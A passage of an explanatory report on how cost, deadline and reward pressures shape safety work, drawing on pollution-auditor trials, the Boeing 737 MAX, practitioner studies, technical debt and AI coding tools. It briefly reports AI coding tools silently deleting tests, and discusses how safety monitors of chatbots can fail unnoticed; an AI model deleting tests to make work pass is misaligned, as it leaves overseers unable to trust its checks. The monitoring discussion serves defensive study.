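- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually too little to cover proper measurements.
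- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

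The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at factories under the new one. This suggests that the change in incentives caused the reduction, rather than the selection of more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves this difference, because a few readings in the comparison group were very high. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because factories expected the regulator to act on accurate reports mainly when pollution was far above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where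 pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably had some effect of their own.

An evaluator that an AI company chooses and pays has a similar reason to be lenient, since the company might not hire it again after a critical report. Formal safeguards may not be enough to prevent this leniency. Gujarat already required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at the same factory, and could ban them for inaccurate reports. A regulator or shared industry fund could instead assign evaluators to AI companies, pay them a fixed fee, and have another team repeat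 some of their tests.

Auditing AI models would be harder than auditing pollution, which has legal limits and standard methods of measurement. A second team could rerun an evaluator's test to check the score, but this wouldn't reveal whether the evaluator had chosen an easy test. Planting known faults in a model could help show how thoroughly evaluators had examined it. Evaluators would also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where auditors have a lot to learn.

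### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, and pilots were largely unaware that the software existed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes strong pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money and considered cutting 8,000 hours of work on a flight simulator. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for an additional airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might have forced airlines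 to train pilots in simulators. Boeing later gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

More testing might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing already had evidence of the danger. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training. Cost and schedule pressure therefore affected how staff used and shared safety information, as well as how much testing they did.

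Some of the people responsible for passing on such information had a conflict of interest like that of Gujarat's auditors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets some Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf. Four of these employees knew about the slow response in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure".

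Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the successful use of MCAS in a military tanker as sufficient evidence of its safety, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it tested a model only as a chatbot and then let the model control people's email and files.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules. If it did, meeting the requirements did not ensure that the aircraft was safe. The case also can't show how often schedule pressure leads to accidents, or that it was the main cause of these crashes. Boeing's engineers might have made their mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react even without a deadline.

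### Limits of the comparison

Researchers can detect small changes in injury rates because injuries are common, but severe AI incidents are too rare for this. Suppose two equal groups of AI companies have true incident rates that differ by 10%. If incidents are independent, a researcher would need about 1,650 incidents in the safer group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If one group had twice the rate of the other, about 24 incidents in the safer group would be enough. An effect as small as those in the injury studies could therefore remain undetectable in AI for a long time.

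The causes of common injuries may also differ from those of disasters. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between construction companies' injury rates and deaths, so a cash shortage that leads to more sprains and cuts won't necessarily lead to more disasters. Airlines provide somewhat closer evidence on disasters. Cohn and Wardlaw cite two studies, from 1990 and 1997, that found more serious accidents at less profitable airlines.

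Companies also bear much of the cost when their own workers get hurt. They may have to pay compensation, stop production or offer higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with injury rates one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less, although poor management might explain both the injuries and the lower value. An AI company may bear much less of the cost when its model harms people who never bought it. Financial pressure could then reduce safety investment by more than it does in the injury studies, unless courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for the harm.

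## What practitioners report about time, staff and rewards

Thousands of employees at AI companies have told researchers about their deadlines, staffing and rewards, but these studies rarely measure what happened to people affected by the products. By contrast, the researchers who studied workplace injuries could count accidents but mostly had to infer what companies had cut.

### A review of 161 studies

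Deng and colleagues published the largest review of this research in August 2026. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and journals in other fields, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people working in industry. Their search ended in August 2025, and the earliest paper they found was from 2019.

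Almost all the evidence in the review is what people said about their work. Most of the studies used interviews, 28 used surveys, with 201 participants on average, and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and controlled experiments were very rare.

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025. But this is a count of papers, not companies, and a paper can mention a problem that only some of its participants described.

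The participants also had a stake in the answer. Many did responsible AI work themselves, and specialists in almost any field might say their work deserves more staff and time. To find out whether companies neglect this work more than other work, researchers would have to ask the same questions of other specialists, such as the people who maintain payment systems. The reviewers had a stake too, since all nine have written papers that met the review's criteria and five work at Microsoft Research. They might overstate the neglect because they work in the field, though some might understate it because they work for a large AI company.

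### How the work gets squeezed

The studies are more useful for explaining how low priority affects the work. Product teams and model developers often set the timetable and budget that responsible AI staff have to work within. Participants in two of the more recent studies said short deadlines had limited them to superficial tests for bias, and that they could have done deeper analysis with more time.

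*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They said that product teams often consulted them only after training a model. If, for example, a team asks for a review two weeks before launch and retraining would take four weeks, the reviewer can still suggest a filter or a warning, but fixing a problem in the training data would mean missing the launch date. Participants had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because the team could still change direction easily.

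According to Deng and colleagues, managers tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to building models, which leaves few people with the skills to test them for fairness. Designers and policy specialists are also scarce, and their jobs are often insecure. The remaining staff take on work outside their roles, which many studies link to burnout. Some participants said that colleagues had chosen other work because it had more resources, so a staff shortage can lead to a larger one.

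Senior managers often resist responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back a team that got in the way of somebody's launch.

Under these conditions, reviews can turn into box-ticking. In Holmström's model, people manipulate a process measure because they gain from it. Participants in these studies instead describe people who want to do a proper review but only have time to fill in the form. This problem could persist even if a company removed every bonus for completed forms.

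Lack of time and staff is only part of the problem. More than 120 of the studies also found that people doing responsible AI work lacked expertise or training. In one from 2023, many participants ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Poor training may itself result from low priority, but longer deadlines alone would not fix it.

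The problem seems to be worse at start-ups. In a 2021 study, people at small companies knew they should check their models for bias but could do little of this because of the pressure to survive, as the theory of funding pressure predicts.

### Who pays for slowing a launch

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations about what their employers rewarded. They reported in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) that companies most commonly measured these people on work that brought in revenue. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and lost customers, so responsible AI staff tried to describe their own work in those terms, though the terms often didn't fit it. Responsible AI work generally didn't count in performance reviews. Some companies rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them.

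Eleven of the 26 participants did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. These volunteers resemble the engineer in the worked example of the multitask model, who takes care because it is satisfying, without being paid for it. Their employers benefited from that motive but did little to support it. The proportion of volunteers can't be generalised to the industry, because the researchers found participants through personal recommendations and looked for people already doing this work.

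A few years later, Ali and colleagues described what happened to people who tried to slow things down. Many companies had a "North Star" metric, a single number such as revenue or monthly users that every team was supposed to improve. Managers were likely to judge people by their contribution to it, so an employee who held up a launch to investigate a possible harm could damage their own prospects and their colleagues'. One participant said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky because the company's process made no provision for it. Another had started a company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, without the seniority or protection the job needed.

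Someone who delays work by raising a problem is in a weak position even when they are right. Everyone can see the delay and who caused it, but if the company fixes the problem, it is hard to prove that harm would have occurred. Several participants thought the pressure was greater for women and members of minorities, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

Few of these staff could order a change, so they relied on persuasion and personal contacts. Frequent reorganisations kept breaking those contacts, and one intern's team had three managers in three months. Many colleagues didn't know the specialists existed. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether their employer had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

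Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, since people with bad experiences might be the most eager to talk or the most afraid to. One of the few participants from outside the field, a director at a large company, gave a very different account. He said that a small team couldn't audit all of the company's products, that each team had its own launch reviews, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced. His first point is reasonable, but the last is less convincing because academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

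### What has improved

In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, fairness testing usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. Studies published since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs, established testing procedures and oversight committees. A minority of Ali and colleagues' participants worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. These requirements directly address the problem of late involvement, and they mean that no individual has to volunteer to hold up a project.

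Part of the apparent improvement could come from a change in whom researchers interviewed. Once companies create specialist jobs, researchers can interview the people who hold them, and specialists will describe a more organised process than volunteers would. A study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 avoids this problem. They, too, thought that companies had started treating AI ethics as more important, although this was their impression rather than a record of what the companies did.

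Before 2023, people often failed to record how they had built and tested a model, partly because nobody rewarded them for doing so. Documentation has since become more routine, and a few recent studies found that good documentation of model evaluations now counts towards some people's performance targets. Under the multitask model, this should produce more documentation, but whether it produces more careful evaluation depends on who judges the documents and how. A manager who checks only that a document exists rewards people for writing it, whether or not they evaluated the model carefully. Some practitioners already worry that their documents serve compliance more than reflection. In the studies from 2024 and 2025, participants still reported that responsible AI work had far fewer staff than model development.

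### A survey of product managers

Unlike interviews, a survey can show how often rewards and careful practice go together. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 interviews with a survey of 303 people who worked in product management and used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The survey asked which of eight responsible practices they followed. It also asked whether their organisation had leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI, written principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives to use it responsibly.

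| Practice | Share of respondents | Statistically significant link with incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | No |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% | Yes |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% | Yes |
| Documenting data or models for others | 30.7% | No |
| Using methods that help explain a model's output | 30.4% | Yes |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% | Yes |
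| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | 14.2% | Yes |

Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, was the least common of the eight practices. It is also the closest of them to the safety tests that frontier developers run. About a fifth of respondents reported none of the eight.

Leadership commitment, principles and policies were each significantly linked to all eight practices, while incentives were linked to six. Smith and colleagues conclude that resource-intensive practices needing several people depend on incentives, while a product manager can do less demanding things alone. The results roughly fit that conclusion. Incentives were linked to all five practices they class as resource-intensive, but also to one of the three less demanding ones, asking about a model's data or limitations. In a survey of this size, the lack of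 a significant link doesn't show that incentives have no effect on the other two.

The survey measured the strength of each link as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 4 would raise those odds to 1, or a 50% chance, making the practice two and a half times as likely, not four times. Depending on the practice, the odds ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 for leadership commitment, from 1.83 to 7.06 for principles and from 2.20 to 14.44 for policies.

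The highest odds ratio, 14.44, is for policies and adversarial testing, and the paper says that having a policy makes such testing up to fourteen times more likely. But if 2% of people without a policy did such testing, that odds ratio would mean that about 23% of people with one did, which is roughly 11 times as many. The figure is also imprecise, because only about 43 respondents did any adversarial testing.

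None of these links shows that a policy or a promise from the chief executive causes people to do more. A company that takes safety seriously may write a policy and also hire people who would test their products anyway. Or a team may start testing first, and the company may later write a policy to match. Part of the link with training may exist because many employees learn from a course on responsible AI that their company has principles. Each respondent also reported both the conditions and the practices, so someone who cares about the subject may be more likely to notice, remember or exaggerate both.

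The sample is also only loosely connected to AI development. Fewer than half of the survey respondents called themselves product managers, only about 20% worked in information technology, and people could qualify just by using generative AI for everyday tasks. The interview participants were closer to the field, as 80% worked in the technology industry. Google funded the study, and a large Californian technology company circulated the invitation to its staff and partners on the understanding that it would not see their answers.

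Interviewees described a direct conflict between working carefully and getting promoted. One said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". But rewards for responsible work would achieve little if nobody knew what counted as responsible. In the survey, 77% said that they or their team struggled with a lack of clarity about what responsible use looked like, while 37% reported a lack of incentives.

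Practitioners interviewed by Ali and colleagues thought that product managers controlled whether a team had time for ethical concerns. But product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues often said that more senior managers made such decisions, or assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with the concerns. If everyone assumes that someone else has decided or checked, a product can launch without anyone having judged it safe enough.

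### Arguments for and against investing

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners try to win support in four main ways: making the work easier to do, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, or appealing to regulation. Some of Rakova and colleagues' participants argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Others asked in meetings what would happen if a journalist found out.

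One of Ali and colleagues' participants took another approach, rarely saying "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offering to help them make a better product. This works when ethics work also improves the product, as with fixing a speech recogniser that fails for some accents. It is less useful for a failure that no customer would notice.

However, product teams said they had no time, or feared that changes would make their models less accurate and reduce revenue. One participant who often heard the concern about accuracy said he hadn't seen it come true. Engineers also asked what score their model had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, but there was often no agreed answer.

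People who want to restrict a feature face a higher standard of proof than people who want to launch it. A former intern at a company that depended on user engagement described having to show that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. The company could measure lost engagement within days, but it would have had to predict the cost of a future harm. This evidence would be even harder to find for rare and severe incidents, so a company that demands it will nearly always decide to launch.

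Justifying ethics and safety work as profitable can also distort that work. Some studies describe companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when they suited the business. Customer demand is also a limited source of support. In two studies, work on explaining models' outputs gained support after customers asked for it, but customers are unlikely to ask for tests of whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon.

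### What staff at frontier developers report

Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score job or loan applicants, and they cover fairness, privacy and explainability much more than severe risks. It is unclear whether Deng and colleagues' findings apply to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, so they call for research inside them. Safety work at these companies could have more authority than a fairness review elsewhere, since frontier developers generally have a safety framework and specialist staff, but they also face stronger competition.

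Most of the recent accounts come from journalists. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a government-commissioned report that had found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. These accounts show that the concern isn't confined to a few people who have resigned, but not what share of staff agree, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. People may also fear the technology whether or not their team had enough time to test it.

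The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what prevents more caution. It draws on a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, six of whom said that some staff were urging executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. The obstacles it describes are planned share listings at Anthropic and OpenAI, competition from Chinese developers, and a fear that an agreement between companies to slow down might break competition law. According to two people who attended a staff meeting, Altman said there that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies. This fits the race models, in which a company may prefer to slow down only if its rivals do, but an executive also has reason to tell worried staff that the obstacle is outside the company.

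Employees can only correct a bad decision if they are willing to object to it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. This matches what Ali and colleagues heard, but the category "AI workers" is broad and may include few people at frontier developers.

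AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger protection for AI employees, has interviewed people inside frontier companies. It reports in *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* that many didn't know about or didn't trust their employer's internal channels for raising concerns, and expected subtle consequences for using them. This matters because employees usually try those channels first. In the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, about three-quarters of award recipients had initially raised the problem internally. AIWI's findings support its campaign, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

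AIWI's anonymous survey with Coventry University may provide a larger source of evidence. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and was still collecting responses in June 2026. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their employers assess the concerns they do raise. The listed topics do not include deadlines, staffing or promotion.

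## Technical debt when teams are judged by output

People may misremember how rushed they were, but software projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can check whether faster work produced worse code. These records don't show all the technical debt in an AI system, because much of it lies in the data and in the connections between programs, which the usual tools for inspecting code don't cover.

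### How debt builds up in machine learning systems

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how machine learning systems become hard to change. It draws on their experience and includes no measurements. Its examples are systems that filter spam or choose advertisements, not chatbots.

Sculley and colleagues argued that the parts of a machine learning system are entangled. A model learns how much weight to give each input based on all the others, so changing one input can alter the effect of the rest. Engineers therefore can't test a fix on its own. Inputs may also come from a system that another team can change at any time. Ordinary programming tools can list which programs depend on a piece of code, but Sculley and colleagues found few that did the same for data.

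Other teams may read a model's output from a shared log without telling the model's owners, who then can't know what a change will break. Two systems can also influence each other through their users, which Sculley and colleagues call a hidden feedback loop. If one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, improving the first changes what people click on in the second.

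An original example shows how these problems can turn an improvement into a failure:

1. A team builds a model that scores chatbot conversations from 0 to 1 for signs of danger and writes the scores to a shared log. The scores are too high, but they put conversations in roughly the right order.
2. Another team, short of time, starts sending every conversation that scores at least 0.8 to human reviewers. It doesn't tell the first team. Reviewers receive 1,000 conversations a day, of which 600 are dangerous.
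3. The first team corrects the scores. Of those 1,000 conversations, 700 have an even chance of being dangerous and now score 0.5, as they should. The team's tests all show an improvement.
4. Reviewers now receive 300 conversations a day, of which 250 are dangerous. They no longer see the other 350 dangerous ones, and the fall in alerts looks like good news.
5. The reviewers' verdicts go into a database that the first team uses for training. It now contains few borderline cases, so the next version of the model learns less about them.

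The second team could have asked for a fixed copy of the old scores, but someone would have had to maintain it and eventually replace it. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers tend to use whatever signal is most convenient, especially under deadline pressure. The shortcut saved the second team time and left others to deal with the consequences, as the theory of shared maintenance predicts, but a manager who judged by output would have considered both teams successful.

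### Undervalued work on data

Staff who collect, label and check data have a similar problem, because careful data work is harder to report than a model's accuracy score. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and suicide prevention.

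Of these practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes growing trouble later, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one example, developers used very clean images to train models to detect eye disease. This helped the models perform well in development, but specks of dust on the images made them fail in real use. Other cascades forced teams to redo expensive work or abandon a project.

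The interviews can't show how often AI projects fail for this reason, since the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and had no comparison group. But they suggest that good intentions don't prevent such failures, since the participants knew that data quality mattered and cared deeply about the people their systems served. Many had not learned how to work with field partners or specialists such as doctors, so better rewards for data work would have solved only part of the problem.

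### What happened when projects adopted an AI coding tool

AI tools make code take much less effort to produce, so targets for the amount of code are even easier to meet. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a program in which AI can edit many files and run commands. They identified the projects by the Cursor settings files developers had saved with their code, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025.

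They compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that showed no sign of using Cursor. They used each adopter's own history, along with changes at projects that hadn't adopted the tool, to estimate what would have happened without it. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | How it changed over time |
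|---|---|---|
| Saved changes to the code (commits) | +3%, not statistically significant | Up 55% in the first month, with no clear gain after the second |
| Lines of code added | +29% | Up three- to fivefold in the first month, with no clear gain after the second |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% | Increase persisted |
| Complexity of the code | +42% | Increase persisted |
| Share of duplicated code | +7%, not statistically significant | No clear change |

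The warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as it grows. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Most of the extra debt therefore came from having more code rather than from each line being worse.

He and colleagues also estimated how technical debt affected later work. By their coefficients, doubling a project's complexity reduces the code added the following month by about 39%, and doubling its warnings reduces it by about 33%. The paper reports 64.5% and 50.3%, apparently because of a sign error in converting the coefficients to percentages. At the corrected rate, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce new code by about 22%, far too little to cancel the initial surge. He and colleagues think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor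 and stopped using it. Projects continued to produce more code in months when developers were still updating their Cursor settings.

The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and many had no formal testing staff. A company with compulsory reviews might catch more problems. The checker's warnings also include false alarms, and the study didn't count failures that affected users. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the effect sizes may be out of date. No one in the study rewarded these developers for output. The results show what can happen when code becomes easy to produce, and a company that also rewards people for producing it would presumably get more code.

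### More releases, and more that need repair

Most of the evidence from companies comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that studies how organisations build and release software. It measures throughput (how often and how quickly changes reach users) and instability (how often releases need urgent repair or unplanned follow-up work).

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Among otherwise similar respondents, those who relied more on AI reported higher throughput and higher instability. The effects were small, at no more than about 0.2 standard deviations. In the previous year's survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. Teams had apparently learned to release software faster with AI, but not more reliably.

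DORA found no evidence that heavier AI use reduced the harm from instability. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing some engineers' argument that instability matters less when a team can repair mistakes quickly. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster, "and then stability kind of comes second".

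The survey relies on people's accounts of their own work, which can be badly wrong. DORA cites a trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. DORA also counts trust in AI's output as part of AI adoption, so heavy adopters would be expected to rate their code more highly. The same bias would make them less likely to report instability, so their reports of it are more convincing. But many developers now let AI work on code without close supervision, which 61% of respondents had never done.

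DORA's later report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), offers a financial framework rather than a new survey. It warns companies to expect a temporary fall in productivity when they adopt AI, partly because developers must check more code. If one developer writes code faster but security staff still review it by hand, unreviewed code accumulates.

Records from other companies show a similar bottleneck. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, but their organisations delivered software no faster overall. Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits from showing that individual output is a poor guide. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a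 2026 survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output, and a manager who counted only what developers produced would miss that time.

### Ranking staff by how much AI they use

Some technology companies have begun to measure how much AI their staff use, often by counting tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. "Tokenmaxxing" is the practice of using as many tokens as possible. Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing* reports that managers at Meta and Shopify had started to consider AI use in performance reviews, and that staff at Meta and OpenAI competed on internal rankings.

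An employee at Meta ranked about 85,000 colleagues by how many AI tokens they used. According to Fortune (2026), they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. The top user's tokens would cost more than $1.4 million at the list price of the model Fortune used for its estimate. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals.

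Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by token use, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Officially, the rankings didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them anyway. Some employees used an internal tool to run unnecessary tasks. Amazon soon dropped its rankings, and Fortune reported in July 2026 that a senior vice-president at the company had told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

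This is close to Holmström's model of a measure that counts useful and useless effort equally. *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that the companies couldn't work out how much value AI had created, so they measured how much people used it. Fortune also quotes the argument that most people won't try something new without an incentive. A ranking might therefore be useful for a few weeks while staff learn a tool, then become harmful once they know how to raise their scores.

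The same Chinese article reports that 26 employees sued Meta after it cut nearly 8,000 jobs in May 2026. Tracking token use began as encouragement, but the employees allege that the company considered it when choosing whom to dismiss and kept counting during sick leave and parental leave.

None of these reports compared the quality of code before and after a ranking was introduced. They document wasted computing and money, but harm to quality is only feared. That fear is reasonable at Amazon, because the tool that staff used to inflate their scores could also trigger code releases. But SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, considers the stories about Meta and Uber overstated and says it didn't find the same problems at other organisations. It reports that limits on AI spending are now normal and range from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Such limits remove the reason to waste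 tokens, but a developer close to the limit might save tokens by asking AI for fewer tests.

Colleagues can protect quality even when managers measure the wrong thing. Alami and Ernst (2024), in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering*, interviewed 12 engineers about what made them feel responsible for their work. Some described bonuses and blocked promotions, but others cared about their reputation in the team and meeting their colleagues' expectations. Code review supported both. If a team merges 98% more changes without spending more time on reviews, each change gets about half as much review time, which could weaken this protection too.

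### A quality failure that Anthropic's tests missed

In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explains why some users had received worse answers from Claude during August and early September. The faults were in the systems that ran the model, which itself hadn't changed.

One fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally made Claude produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.

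The remaining fault was a case of technical debt. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes made Claude skip the most likely next token. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in another part of the system, which then began to affect users.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that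 day's traffic change. Anthropic said afterwards that it would use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

The account shows that a developer can test a model carefully before release and still give users something that behaves differently. The same could happen with a safety test if engineers ran it on one configuration and the public used another. The account isn't evidence that pressure for output caused the failure, because the company doesn't blame deadlines or rewards in it, though a company has little reason to volunteer that explanation.

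### When debt becomes a safety problem

Technical debt matters more for safety when it leaves a company less able to find a dangerous fault, notice it once the system is in use, or undo it. Most debt is only a nuisance, like untidy code on a billing page, which may slow engineers down without putting anyone in danger.

Testing suffers first, because old shortcuts multiply the number of situations to test. Engineers often try out an idea by adding an optional path to a live program and then leave it there. Ten such on/off options give the program 1,024 configurations, and 20 give it more than a million. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. AI coding tools can also weaken testing directly. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, the researcher Gene Kim describes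 cases in which AI silently deleted tests.

Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, as in the example of the danger scores. Sculley and colleagues recommend checking whether a model's predictions match what actually happens, and limiting how many actions a system can take before a person investigates. In the example, the number of alerts fell, so an upper limit would not have helped. The company would have needed an alarm for unexpected falls as well, or a regular human check of conversations that scored below 0.8.

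Being able to undo a change gives a company some protection when its tests and monitoring have failed. DORA recommends saving changes often and keeping a reliable way to return to an earlier version, according to @IT's *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026), a Japanese news article. DORA also recommends working in small batches, since large blocks of AI-written code are hard to review. But technical debt can make changes hard to undo. If other teams have already adjusted their systems to a model's new scores, restoring the old scores breaks those systems again. If nobody kept the original training data, engineers may be unable to rebuild the earlier model.

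### The case for taking on debt

Sculley and colleagues accept that teams often have good reasons to take on technical debt. Suppose a shortcut saves a team 10 days now and will take 25 days to fix if the product succeeds. If the product has a 30% chance of success, the expected repair time is 7.5 days, so the shortcut is worth taking. Careful work on a prototype that the company will probably throw away is mostly wasted.

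Better AI tools strengthen this argument by making repairs quicker. If they halved the later work to 12.5 days, the shortcut would be worth taking whenever the chance of success was below 80%, instead of below 40%. He et al. also note that existing complexity measures were designed for code that people write and read, so they may overstate the effort needed when AI maintains the code. However, DORA's finding that faster work didn't offset the harm from instability suggests that many teams weren't yet getting this benefit in 2025.

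Technical debt can improve safety in the short term. If a model is giving people dangerous instructions, adding a crude filter today is better than waiting until next month for a well-designed one. The team should then record what it did, name someone to replace the filter and set a date for doing so. Otherwise, the next engineer may remove the filter without knowing what it blocked.

The calculation justifies a shortcut only if the people who decide to take it know roughly what the consequences will be and will bear them themselves. A company can accept 25 days of extra work for its own engineers. It has a much weaker case for shortcuts in its safety monitoring, because a mistake there may harm outsiders and may go unnoticed until it does.

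## Safety resources, testing and commitments at frontier developers

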